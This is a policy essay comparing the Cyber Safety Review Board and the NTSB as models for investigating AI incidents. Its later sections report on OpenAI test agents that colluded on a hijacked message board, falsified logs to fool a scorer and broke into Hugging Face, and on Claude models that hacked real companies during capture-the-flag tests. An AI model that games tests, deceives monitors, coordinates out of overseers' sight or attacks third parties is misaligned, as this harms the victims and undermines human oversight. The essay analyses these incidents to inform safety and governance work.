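Knake and colleagues thought that companies disclose as little about an incident as the law requires, and that those that volunteer more do so in a way that lets them control the story. They therefore saw internal reviews and hired investigators as no substitute for an independent inquiry. They also expected companies not to cooperate fully with a board that could only request information, and concluded that the board would probably need subpoena power. SolarWinds was a partial exception, because the incident was so prominent that investigators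 might still learn something from a voluntary review.

Confidentiality was harder to settle. Attackers would study any report for ideas, so the board might have to classify some sections. Victims also needed to be able to describe their mistakes without fear of punishment, but too much protection would let companies escape responsibility for poor security. Knake and colleagues wanted a balance but admitted it would be difficult to find.

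President Biden set the board's main features in his executive order of May 2021, which directed the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to create it. Shostack later recalled that the order came out while the workshop team was still preparing its report. The board's first members took their seats in February 2022. A president cannot create subpoena power by executive order, so the board started without the subpoena power the report would call for.

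The board also could not start a review until the president, the head of DHS or the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which is part of DHS, assigned one (Hanson 2026, *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant*). CISA managed and funded the board, according to MeriTalk. The NTSB was in a similar position before 1974, when it was part of the Department of Transportation. Biden's order had told the board to begin with SolarWinds, but its first review was of something else.

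### Company employees as judges

The board launched with 15 members. Robert Silvers, a DHS undersecretary, chaired it, and Heather Adkins, a security executive at Google, was deputy chair. Other members came from agencies such as the FBI and the National Security Agency (NSA), and from companies including Microsoft, Verizon and Palo Alto Networks. Corporate Compliance Insights described the board as volunteer, so its private-sector members reviewed incidents alongside their ordinary jobs.

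The CSRB solved the problem of expertise differently from the party system. Boeing's engineers had an obvious interest in the Flight 427 investigation. They could run tests and argue for their theory, but they had no say in the findings. A company employee on the CSRB did have a say, and the public had to trust that the employer's interests did not affect that employee's judgment.

The board relied on recusal, in which a member with a conflict of interest stays out of the review. Recusal works well for plain conflicts, such as a Microsoft employee in a review of Microsoft. It is less clear what to do about an employee of Google, which competes with Microsoft for cloud customers, or of a security firm whose products have to work with Microsoft's. Even a member with no stake in the case may remember that their own employer could be reviewed next.

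In 2025 Andrew Garbarino, the Republican who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, told DHS that there was "no accountability mechanism to prevent conflicts of interest" and asked it to review the board's structure before appointing anyone new. His complaint does not show that a conflict distorted any of the board's findings.

Recusal would be harder to use on an AI board. Only a few companies train the most capable models, and they compete for the same customers. If employees of the developer under investigation and of its rivals all recused themselves, the board would lose most of the people it had appointed for their knowledge of such models. The board could keep access to that knowledge by admitting the developer as a party and leaving the conclusions to the board's own staff.

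### Log4j and Lapsus$

The board's first two reviews did not put much pressure on any one company. The first was about Log4j, free software that programmers build into other programs to record events. In late 2021, security researchers revealed a flaw in it that let attackers run their own code on a great many computers. The board reported in July 2022 that vulnerable copies could remain in use for a decade or longer, partly because organisations often did not know that their software contained Log4j. Volunteers maintained Log4j, so no large manufacturer had a product to defend.

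Lapsus$ was a loose group of hackers, some of them teenagers, who broke into well-known companies. The Cyber Safety Review Board noted in its *2023 Year in Review* (2024) that the group often used its access to one victim's network to get into others. Many of its methods were simple, such as taking over an employee's phone number to receive login codes. In its August 2023 report, the board recommended that companies stop relying on codes sent by text message.

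The companies in the Lapsus$ review may have been embarrassed, but they were the victims of a crime and could learn from one another. Neither review shows whether a company would help a board that might blame it.

### The Microsoft Exchange Online review

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to China read the email of more than 500 people at 22 organisations, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to Beijing. They took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The accounts were on Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service.

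The hackers had a stolen signing key. When someone logs in, Microsoft's system issues a digital token that proves who they are and signs it with a key. Anyone who has the key can make valid tokens without a password. The stolen key dated from 2016 and should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a separate flaw let it open business and government accounts too. Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021 but postponed doing so.

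The State Department, a Microsoft customer, found the intrusion before Microsoft did. It had written its own alert, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", which monitored a log of who was opening mailboxes. The department could see that log only because it paid for a premium licence. It contacted Microsoft on June 16, and ten days later Microsoft's staff realised that somebody was forging tokens. In an AI incident, a deployer could similarly hold the records that first reveal a fault in the developer's product, but only if the developer lets its customers keep them.

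The homeland security secretary assigned the review in August. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the board gathered information from 20 organisations. Microsoft gave it extensive briefings and written submissions from November 2023 onwards. The board also asked other large cloud companies how they protected their keys, and received help from US intelligence and law enforcement agencies.

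The board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred". It called Microsoft's security culture "inadequate" and said the company's decisions over time indicated that it had given too little priority to security spending and risk management. The board wanted Microsoft's chief executive and directors to publish a reform plan with dates, and to consider delaying new features until security had improved.

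The board had specific evidence for its judgment about Microsoft's culture. Microsoft had left an old key in use and failed to notice its theft. It had also let an employee of a newly acquired company connect to its network in 2021 without detecting that the employee's laptop was compromised. Other cloud companies had protections that Microsoft lacked, which is evidence that better security was possible. But those companies were describing their own practices, and some were Microsoft's competitors. The board also relied on a separate break-in at Microsoft, disclosed in January 2024, that it had not investigated.

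The board could not establish how or when the hackers got the key. Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses, including a dishonest employee and a quantum computer able to break the encryption, and assigned a team to each, but it still did not know the answer when the board finished. The finding about culture explains why Microsoft was vulnerable and slow to notice, but not how the theft happened. An AI board could face the same problem if it found that a developer had tested a model carelessly but could not work out why the model misbehaved.

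On September 6, 2023, after the review had begun, Microsoft wrote in a blog post that it believed it had found the likely root cause. In November it admitted to the board that the post was inaccurate, but it did not correct the post until March 12, 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked when it would. An NTSB party would have risked its place in the investigation by publishing its own theory of the cause while the investigation was under way. The CSRB could only keep asking about the correction and then, in its report, criticise the delay.

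The board wrote that Microsoft had cooperated fully and, it believed, had answered every question as well as it could. This seems to contradict the prediction that voluntary cooperation would fall short. But the case was as prominent as SolarWinds, the victims included senior officials, and the US government was an important customer. Microsoft would also have gained less by refusing, because the State Department had some of the evidence. A developer with few government contracts and all the transcripts on its own servers would have less reason to help. Even in Microsoft's case, the board could not compel a search for anything the company had failed to mention.

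Readers of the report can check even less. Many of its footnotes cite only "Anonymized" or a meeting between Microsoft and the board. A public docket like the NTSB's would have let readers compare the company's submissions with the findings.

Robert Joyce, a former NSA official who served on the board for this review, later wrote that he had seen Microsoft make a significant effort to improve its security (Joyce (2024), in *Cyber Safety Review Board*). But Microsoft had begun its main security programme before the report appeared, so it is hard to say how much of the effort was due to the board.

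### The board loses its members

In late 2024, the board began to review Salt Typhoon, a Chinese-linked group that had hacked nine US telecommunications companies. On January 20, 2025, the first day of President Trump's second term, the acting homeland security secretary dismissed everyone on the department's advisory committees. The review stopped before any public board had explained the companies' failures.

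The secretary's memo gave the reason as "eliminating the misuse of resources", according to SecurityWeek's *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board*. The order covered many bodies, including an AI safety and security board (Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025)) and an aviation committee founded after the 1988 Pan Am bombing, so its main purpose was probably not to stop the Salt Typhoon review. Saving money was not a very convincing reason to disband the CSRB, whose members were volunteers.

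DHS did not have to leave the board empty, even though a new administration can reasonably want its own advisers and Garbarino's concern about conflicts was a fair reason to redesign it. In a letter released in May 2025, four Democratic senators asked the department to re-establish the board (Senator Warner's office, 2025). By November 2026, DHS had not announced any new members.

Such a board might have examined several failures that month. Microsoft's email service went down for most of a day, the FAA stopped departures nationwide, a software bug at JPMorgan Chase delayed online banking, and the NSA's classified network went offline. Officials did not attribute any of these to hackers. Microsoft wrote its own account, and the FAA began investigating alongside L3Harris, the contractor that had been installing a router at one of the two suspected sites.

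In *Quo iisti CSRB?* (2026), Paul Rosenzweig called the explanations "self-serving" but allowed that they might be accurate. He had proposed an NTSB for cybersecurity in 2018, so he was not neutral about the need for one. It is uncertain whether the old board would have helped. Its charter covered some failures without an attacker, but all three of its completed reviews concerned hacking or a flaw that hackers could use. Members of Congress have proposed successors, some of which would also cover AI.

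### Who may dismiss an investigator

The CSRB's members were easy to dismiss because the board was created by executive order. The NTSB is governed by a statute that allows the president to remove a member only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Even so, in May 2025 a White House official dismissed NTSB member Alvin Brown in a short email that gave no grounds. Brown's term ran until the end of 2026. He sued, and by March 2026 the White House had put John DeLeeuw in his seat.

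Brown's case depended largely on that of Rebecca Slaughter, who had sued after President Trump dismissed her and another member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Supreme Court had let Congress protect FTC members from dismissal without cause. Congress created many later agencies on the assumption that it could give their members similar protection.

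On June 29, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three against Slaughter in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one elected person, and that officials who use that power act for the president and must answer to him, because otherwise voters cannot hold anyone responsible for what those officials do. He added that agencies free from the president do not become neutral experts and often just depend more on Congress.

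The FTC makes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies for large penalties. The Congressional Research Service concluded in *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* that the ruling probably applies to other commissions with executive powers like these. Three dismissed members of the Consumer Product Safety Commission had won their jobs back in a lower court but lost on appeal in September. A judge closed their case on November 30, according to Bicycle Retailer and Industry News' *Fired CPSC commissioners' case officially closed by judge* (2026).

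An accident investigator has a stronger case for being treated differently. Roberts declined to define the limits of executive power, but he cited an older case in which the court contrasted bringing lawsuits with powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which might merely help Congress to legislate. The NTSB's powers seem similar, since it investigates and makes recommendations. Brown's lawyers argued that the board's members did not exercise substantial executive power.

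Judge Dabney Friedrich rejected the argument on October 31. She held that NTSB members wield executive power and that Congress therefore could not protect them from dismissal, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Brown v. Trump*. She also dismissed Brown's separate claim of race discrimination but left him free to try again. A higher court could still disagree about the NTSB. Congress might make courts more likely to uphold such protection for an AI board's members by not giving the board anything like the NTSB's power to hear pilots' appeals, but it would probably be unwise to withhold subpoena power for the same purpose.

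The government's position is partly persuasive for a safety board. Investigators can demand private records and damage a company's reputation, and if they do this badly, someone voters can remove from office should be able to stop them. In dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that history and the court's own precedents let Congress limit the reasons for dismissal (Ballotpedia). Brown's lawyers at Democracy Forward argued that the NTSB has to investigate "without fear or favor to the President or other agencies". The president appoints the head of the FAA, which the NTSB regularly criticises, and a member who can be dismissed by email may hesitate to vote for such criticism.

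There is little sign of this so far. Eight months after Brown's dismissal, the board blamed failures at the FAA and the Army for the Washington collision, and it kept publicly criticising the FAA's responses after the Slaughter ruling. But that accident was so prominent that the findings would have been hard to soften. Pressure is more likely to matter in a case few people are following, where a cautious board might choose to investigate a narrower question.

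A statute still protects a board's existence. Congress created the Chemical Safety Board in 1990 to investigate industrial chemical accidents. The first Trump administration asked Congress several times to end the board's funding, and the second tried again in 2025, but Congress kept funding it. In 2025 the administration argued that the board duplicated work that the environmental and workplace safety regulators could do. But those regulators may have inspected the plant before the accident, so giving them the job would bring back the conflict of interest that an independent board exists to avoid.

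The Chemical Safety Board survived, but for part of 2020 and 2021 it had one member and four empty seats. A president who disliked an AI board could also leave its seats empty, or fill them with friendlier people, without a change in the law. Legislators could make this less effective by requiring the staff to publish the factual evidence before the members vote, as the NTSB does at its hearings. New members could still change the conclusion, but outsiders could see what evidence they had ignored.

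## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident: investigators admitted on the company's terms

The Cyber Safety Review Board had been without members for eighteen months when AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI investigated the incident itself and brought in three outside researchers. The researchers carried out a commissioned investigation, meaning an outside inquiry that exists only because the company under investigation agreed to it and its terms. They learned a good deal, some of it embarrassing to OpenAI, but the company set the dates they covered, supplied the evidence and could remove material from what they published.

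### What happened in July

On July 7, OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents through ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can exploit flaws in software. It had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. OpenAI meant to isolate each agent from the others and from the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of the agents turned an internal software service into a message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files on it.

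Many of these agents had tasks that nobody could complete as instructed. ExploitGym's creators estimate that this is true of roughly 30 to 40% of its target programs. In its technical report on the incident (2026), OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which peaked from July 11 to 13. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face cut off their access on July 13 and disclosed an intrusion on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were involved until July 20, and it told the public a day later.

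### The terms of access

On July 29, OpenAI reached an agreement with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who joined them under contract. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. They took no fee, but they accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they valued at roughly $400,000, to analyse the evidence. This was not income, but they could not have got through the evidence in the time they had without it.

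The agreement listed seven questions that Wijk and colleagues could ask: which models had taken part, what instructions the agents had received, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether ExploitGym had contributed. The first six resembled questions that METR had published the day before in a general proposal for such inquiries, and OpenAI asked for the seventh.

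OpenAI's question was reasonable, and the answer mattered. But answering it meant looking for a cause in a test that other people had designed. The agreement excluded METR's question about how the behaviour had arisen in training, which would have meant looking for a cause inside OpenAI. The investigators also could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, or the quality of the company's own investigation and repairs, or ask whether the incident was part of a broader pattern. The NTSB's case that the rudder caused the crash of Flight 427 relied partly on evidence from two other 737s, which a similar restriction would have excluded.

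OpenAI set the period under investigation as June 26 to July 13. It told the investigators that agents had first gained administrator access to the internal software service on June 26 and had made their last meaningful attack on Hugging Face on July 13. The investigators could not verify the first date, and virtually all the transcripts they read were from July 7 or later. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May and kept breaking into OpenAI's own systems until July 19. The investigators knew about both from OpenAI's presentation at the Black Hat security conference, but their agreement covered neither.

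The investigators also could not use the main model. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that the investigators called HPIM, for "highly persistent internal model", and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had encrypted HPIM after the incident and said that its own researchers could not use it either. This may have been a sensible precaution, but it prevented the investigators from testing whether the model behaved differently when its tasks were solvable or when it had no message board. In the Flight 427 investigation, by contrast, the NTSB could test the plane's power control unit on a bench.

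OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report, although it had agreed from the start that the investigators could describe their scope and terms. A private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI, citing intellectual property, limited the public version to thirty, so the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some details of how HPIM was trained and used. The investigators marked the important redactions in the text and stated that no others affected their conclusions. Readers therefore know roughly where material was removed, but they have to trust the investigators about what it contained.

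### What the investigators found

The agents attacked Hugging Face to cheat on a test, although they already had the answers. Wijk and colleagues wrote that within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any ExploitGym task. But they had read the paper describing the test, and they expected an automated scorer to examine their transcripts and reject any answer obtained in the wrong way. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to get past this check, but OpenAI had not installed it, and they could have received full marks by submitting their answers.

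The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They based this on 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. An AI analyst labelled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in existing solutions or other agents' records. It judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully and thought the two motives were often hard to separate, so the conclusion about motive is less certain than the counts of agents and messages.

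At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained entries that agents had deliberately falsified. The examples the investigators found were small, obvious tests. In their written reasoning, the agents nearly always aimed to deceive the scorer rather than a person, but some attached innocent descriptions to malicious changes they submitted to Hugging Face.

Many agents also wrote that the attack was outside their task. One refused to join in and a few held back from particular actions, but more than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board soon took part. One agent explained its decision to continue by writing "task impossible, peers doing it". A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

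These findings support a diagnosis of misalignment, because the agents recorded that they were exceeding their instructions and carried on. They also implicate OpenAI's choices to give agents impossible tasks, let some run for days and connect them all to one shared service. As in the example of the lender, both explanations seem partly right. The agreement let the investigators study the agents in detail but gave them much less scope to study the company.

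### How two more visits changed the report

OpenAI originally planned one two-day visit. Wijk and colleagues began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected and an incomplete copy of the message board. They asked for more, and OpenAI supplied about 200 further transcripts and the full board, which arrived late on the last day. In their first draft, they wrote that they could not reach confident conclusions.

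On August 3 the investigators sent OpenAI a proposal for data that would show whether they had seen everything relevant. OpenAI said the data would take too long to assemble but invited them back to continue with what they had. During the second visit, on August 5 and 6, they tested for completeness by picking 100 messages at random from the board and searching the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned Hugging Face, and the investigators could match only three of those to an agent.

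OpenAI repeated the test on a larger scale, agreed there was a problem, and estimated that the transcripts held only about 30% of the relevant activity. It then collected almost 1,200 transcripts using a simple search that the investigators could understand. When the investigators returned at OpenAI's invitation on August 15 and 16, they traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that produced them and probably identified the agent behind six more.

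The larger set changed the investigators' findings as well as their confidence in them. They discovered the falsified entries, which an earlier search of the smaller set had missed. They also learned that "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing on the board, was the name of an agent, usually one that had been assigning work to many of the others. They had previously taken it for a stage in one of the agents' projects. If the investigation had ended on July 31, they would have missed much of how the agents organised themselves.

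OpenAI deserves credit for this, because it could have published after the first visit or disputed the test that showed its data was incomplete. The test may also be useful to a future AI board, which will often receive its records from the company it is investigating. Investigators can estimate how much is missing by comparing one set of records with another, provided that a second set exists and nobody has altered both. However, the test could only show that data was missing, and OpenAI still had to decide whether to provide it.

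### Missing records and an unreliable assistant

Wijk and colleagues estimated that even the final set covered only a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main board during the week of the attack. Many transcripts had short gaps, some ended early, and the agents had also communicated elsewhere. By the time OpenAI copied the board on July 20, agents had gained enough control of the system to delete or edit messages. The investigators thought this was unlikely to have affected their copy much, but they could not rule it out.

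Analysing the records was probably a greater problem. Most of the transcripts were too long for anyone to read in the time available, so the investigators gave most of the work to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the attackers. These agents produced well over a thousand pages. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators checked what they could but expected that other errors remained.

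The investigators also noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol tended to accept the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a misleading description, and the analyst failed to make clear that this was deceptive. A second analyst, asked to review the case, replied that the first might have made it sound too worrying, because other agents on the board had approved the change. The investigators saw no sign that either analyst was lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed.

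This dependence is more serious than the NTSB's use of Boeing's models in the Flight 427 investigation, because investigators could partly check those models against flight tests. Running the same analysis with another developer's model would have been a useful check. OpenAI might well have objected to sending its transcripts to a competitor, but the investigators could have avoided that by running a downloadable model on OpenAI's premises.

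### OpenAI's account of the same events

OpenAI and the investigators published separate reports on August 26, which Forlini (2026) compared in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI's report was 37 pages and covered events from May to the aftermath of the attack, while the investigators' was 91 pages, mostly about a single week. OpenAI left out the agents' prompt and quoted little of their messages to one another, illustrating them with a short request from May and a hypothetical example. The investigators quoted many real messages and outlined the agents' instructions.

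OpenAI's report contained the more damaging facts about the company because it covered a longer period. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* highlighted two. In May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to agents in an ExploitGym run, but those on call advised that the run did not have to stop. In early July, the agents' activity crashed the shared software service, and responders found that somebody had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI made repairs and resumed the tests on July 7, the day the runs behind the attack began.

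OpenAI also admitted that its training had probably encouraged the behaviour. In some training tasks, agents broke into parts of their environment to get a result and received a reward for it. This probing became more common during one training run that contributed to HPIM. The outside investigators could not have established this under their agreement, and OpenAI could have withheld it.

But OpenAI described the attack as "an outlier scenario involving a rare and unexpected confluence of events". That is a fair description of the attack's scale, but less so of the agents' habits, some of which grew during training, according to OpenAI's own evidence. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had also documented 44 incidents, across four companies, in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. The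 questions OpenAI had kept out of the investigation included whether July's events belonged to a pattern.

OpenAI also emphasised that its commercial products have protections that the test lacked. In preliminary experiments, it found that the software and instructions it uses in production could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise systems during ExploitGym. This result matters to OpenAI's customers, but the investigators did not verify it because the company's safeguards were outside their scope. However, Wijk and colleagues remarked that one of the missing protections, a filter for dangerous cyber activity, would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

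The two reports differ on some points within the agreed questions. OpenAI wrote that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online" and described the attack on Hugging Face as an attempt to find or steal answers. The investigators thought the agents were mainly trying to learn about the scorer. OpenAI also wrote that none of the tampering it had observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use, but the investigators found false entries in the transcripts OpenAI had given them. Both could be true if the graders and monitors rely on a different record from those transcripts. At the NTSB, a technical review meeting might have settled that before anyone published. In this case, OpenAI had read the investigators' drafts, but the investigators had not seen OpenAI's report.

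Neither report explains the decisions of OpenAI's managers. OpenAI wrote that the existence and significance of the message board "were not apparent to leaders" responsible for detecting and responding to incidents in early July. It did not explain why the information had not reached them, and it said that a separate review of its procedures was continuing. The blogger thezvi (2026) complained in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that OpenAI had shown little self-reflection about its decision-making and safety culture. IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* mentions media reports that somebody had warned OpenAI that its training approach could lead to incidents like this one. After the Alaska Airlines blowout, the NTSB examined how Boeing trained and supervised its staff, as well as the missing bolts. A comparable finding about OpenAI would have to cover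 who received such warnings and who allowed the tests to resume.

### Whether the investigation was independent

OpenAI called the work of METR and Redwood "an independent review of model behavior". Some online critics replied that a review is not independent if the company under investigation can choose its scope and redact the report. They also pointed out that METR will need OpenAI's permission to investigate the next incident, and that OpenAI gained favourable publicity from the word "independent".

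Wijk and colleagues acknowledged this problem in an unusually frank footnote. They explained that METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies and does not want to discourage them from sharing bad news, and that these concerns had affected their judgment as they drafted, edited and negotiated redactions. They also changed some of the emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments on their drafts. They still stood by their substantive conclusions. They thought early access for outsiders was very valuable and that OpenAI had set an excellent precedent.

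Their argument has some force. No law required OpenAI to show anyone its agents' raw reasoning, but it handed over more than a thousand unredacted transcripts while its own investigation was still going on. If the public punishes a company that opens its records more than one that keeps them closed, other companies will have a reason to keep theirs closed. OpenAI also took a legal risk, because the rule that keeps NTSB reports out of damages suits does not cover a report by METR. The week the reports came out, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI about the incident, Axios reported.

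But an investigator who has to worry about being invited back faces pressure that the NTSB does not. The board could blame the FAA and the Army for the Washington collision without risking its access to the next crash. METR had also worked with OpenAI before. METR's *gpt-oss methodology review* (2025) discloses that METR had reviewed some of the company's safety tests under a nondisclosure agreement, and that OpenAI had to approve the resulting post before publication. The 2026 terms seem to have been better, since METR could at least describe them.

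METR kept its access to OpenAI after the report. In October, METR announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring system and had found several new weaknesses. This is some evidence that OpenAI can tolerate criticism, but it doesn't show how the company would have reacted to a report that blamed its executives, because the agreement had ruled out such a report.

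There is little reason to think the investigators softened their main findings. They described hundreds of agents knowingly joining an attack, which OpenAI would hardly have chosen to publicise, and they listed the weaknesses in their own work at length. The scope of the investigation had more influence on what the public learned. Most of the agreed questions were about the agents, so even a scrupulous report was bound to be mostly about them. According to Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described the agents on the board as several AI "civilizations" after the reports appeared, and critics complained that this drew attention away from OpenAI's responsibility and its lax security.

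Senators soon asked about the company's conduct. Richard Blumenthal wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on September 9 (midian182, *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*). Senator Hawley sent 16 questions, including some about how OpenAI had responded to the attack (IAPP, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). Senators can ask about management, but their inquiries are adversarial and public, and OpenAI's lawyers will presumably help write the answers.

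### The NTSB's arrangement in reverse

OpenAI admitted the investigators on its own terms and held almost every important power, whereas in an NTSB investigation the agency admits the company.

| Subject | NTSB party system | OpenAI investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Admission | The NTSB admits the company | OpenAI admitted the investigators |
| Scope | The NTSB decides what to investigate | OpenAI set the dates and had to agree to the questions |
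| Evidence | The NTSB can compel it | The investigators could request it |
| The company's own inquiry | The company must hand over its findings | The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication |
| Draft analysis | The company has no right to see it | OpenAI read and commented on several drafts |
| Trade secrets | The NTSB can publish them if a key finding depends on them | OpenAI could remove them |
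| Public record | A docket of factual evidence | The report, with thirty quotations from the agents' raw reasoning |

Letting a company comment on a draft is acceptable in itself. England's HSSIB must allow it, and OpenAI's staff probably corrected some mistakes. But HSSIB can reject a comment if it explains why, while the investigators could not reject a redaction of non-public information.

OpenAI was also free to discuss the incident publicly during the investigation. It gave its Black Hat presentation on August 5, the day the investigators began their second visit. Under the NTSB's rules, a party that presented its account of an accident during an open investigation would risk the treatment Tesla and Boeing received. OpenAI broke no rule, because its agreement was not designed to restrain the company. The presentation gave the public useful information three weeks early, but it also let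 OpenAI explain the incident before the investigators did.

OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to assist its outside lawyers in the company's internal inquiry, an arrangement that may allow it to claim legal privilege over some of the firm's work. METR and Redwood had no right to see CrowdStrike's findings. Under the NTSB's rules, OpenAI would have had to hand them over despite this arrangement.

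No other company had a role in the investigation either. Hugging Face had its own records of the attack and good reason to challenge OpenAI's account of it. The investigators used its published timeline, but Hugging Face did not help them gather evidence or question OpenAI's choice of transcripts. The maker of the shared software service might also have helped explain how the agents took control of it. The NTSB would probably have considered admitting both companies as parties, for the same reason it wanted an airline and a pilots' union to take part alongside Boeing.

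METR and Redwood had some bargaining power, because they could have quit and explained why, and OpenAI wanted a report it could call independent. But they would have had to leave most of the evidence behind. They wrote parts of the report away from OpenAI's offices, and Wijk and colleagues noted several details that they could no longer check from there.

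## The Claude cybersecurity incidents: a developer revises its own diagnosis

Two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching its own records for similar incidents. By the next day it had found three in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, and it later found a fourth. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic mainly blamed faulty test arrangements. By September 9 it had concluded that the models were also misaligned. Its own researchers revised the diagnosis before any outside investigator had reported, so the case is a good test of how well a developer can investigate itself.

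### Four break-ins during tests

All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of information. A contractor, Irregular, built the test environments. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access and set no limits on where they could look. But a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet, and neither company noticed until July.

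The earliest incident, in January, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that had accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to quit, but a fault in Anthropic's testing software kept the exercise running. During the run, it tried to quit seven more times, and it also broke into a third party's machine and read one person's information.

In four runs of another exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched the fictional target's. It downloaded user data and, in the most aggressive run, deleted a user's account. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used login details leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. An unreleased research model was working on a target that the test environment shut down on a timer. The model searched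 for the missing target, broke into an unrelated company's system, and stopped when it recognised that the company was real.

### The first diagnosis

Anthropic's July report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), describes the events as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that runs a test). Anthropic had told the models they were offline, so they had some reason to treat whatever they reached as part of the exercise. Anthropic still criticised how far Mythos 5 had gone to publish its package, whatever the model believed. But it was somewhat reassured that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped without prompting.

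Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been sealed off as intended. The diagnosis was weak where it relied on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then decided that the internet was fake, partly because the computers' clocks gave the year as 2026, which was correct.

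By August 31, Anthropic was describing an operational security failure and two alignment issues (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

### What the reruns showed

Anthropic's September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), calls those two issues biased reasoning and recklessness. Biased reasoning means reading the evidence selectively, in ways that justify continuing, and recklessness means pursuing a task even when doing so could cause harm. Anthropic also admitted that "we should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed" when the only basis was Claude's own account.

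To look for bias, Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each result from the incident in isolation. The copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems, whereas Mythos 5 had clearly recognised only 1% as real during the incident. For the research model, the figures were 66% and 31% over the period when it was debating whether the internet was real. So both models could read the evidence better than they had. But the fresh copies presumably had not seen Anthropic's false statement that there was no internet access, and the original models' trust in that statement may explain some of the gap.

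The reruns are better evidence about recklessness. Researchers restarted a model from a point partway through its original run, usually after changing something it would see, and recorded what it did next.

| Model | What Anthropic changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Added signs that the internet was real | No significant change in behaviour |
| Mythos 5 | Stated outright that a server was on the public internet | No rerun continued by the original route, but 22% looked for a simulated alternative |
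| Research model | Nothing, but restarted it where it had originally stopped | 5.5% stopped within ten actions |
| Research model | Offered a way to quit without penalty | All quit within four turns of finding the target gone |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice on the company's system forbidding access | Reruns that touched the system fell from about 69% to 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | Added an operator's note forbidding access | None touched the system |

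If Mythos 5 had attacked only because it thought the internet was fake, it should have attacked less often when it doubted that. When it was about to commit to its plan, adding signs that the target was real raised the share of reruns in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. But it went ahead in about 45% of reruns with or without those signs. This is the clearest reason to reject the explanation given in July for Mythos 5.

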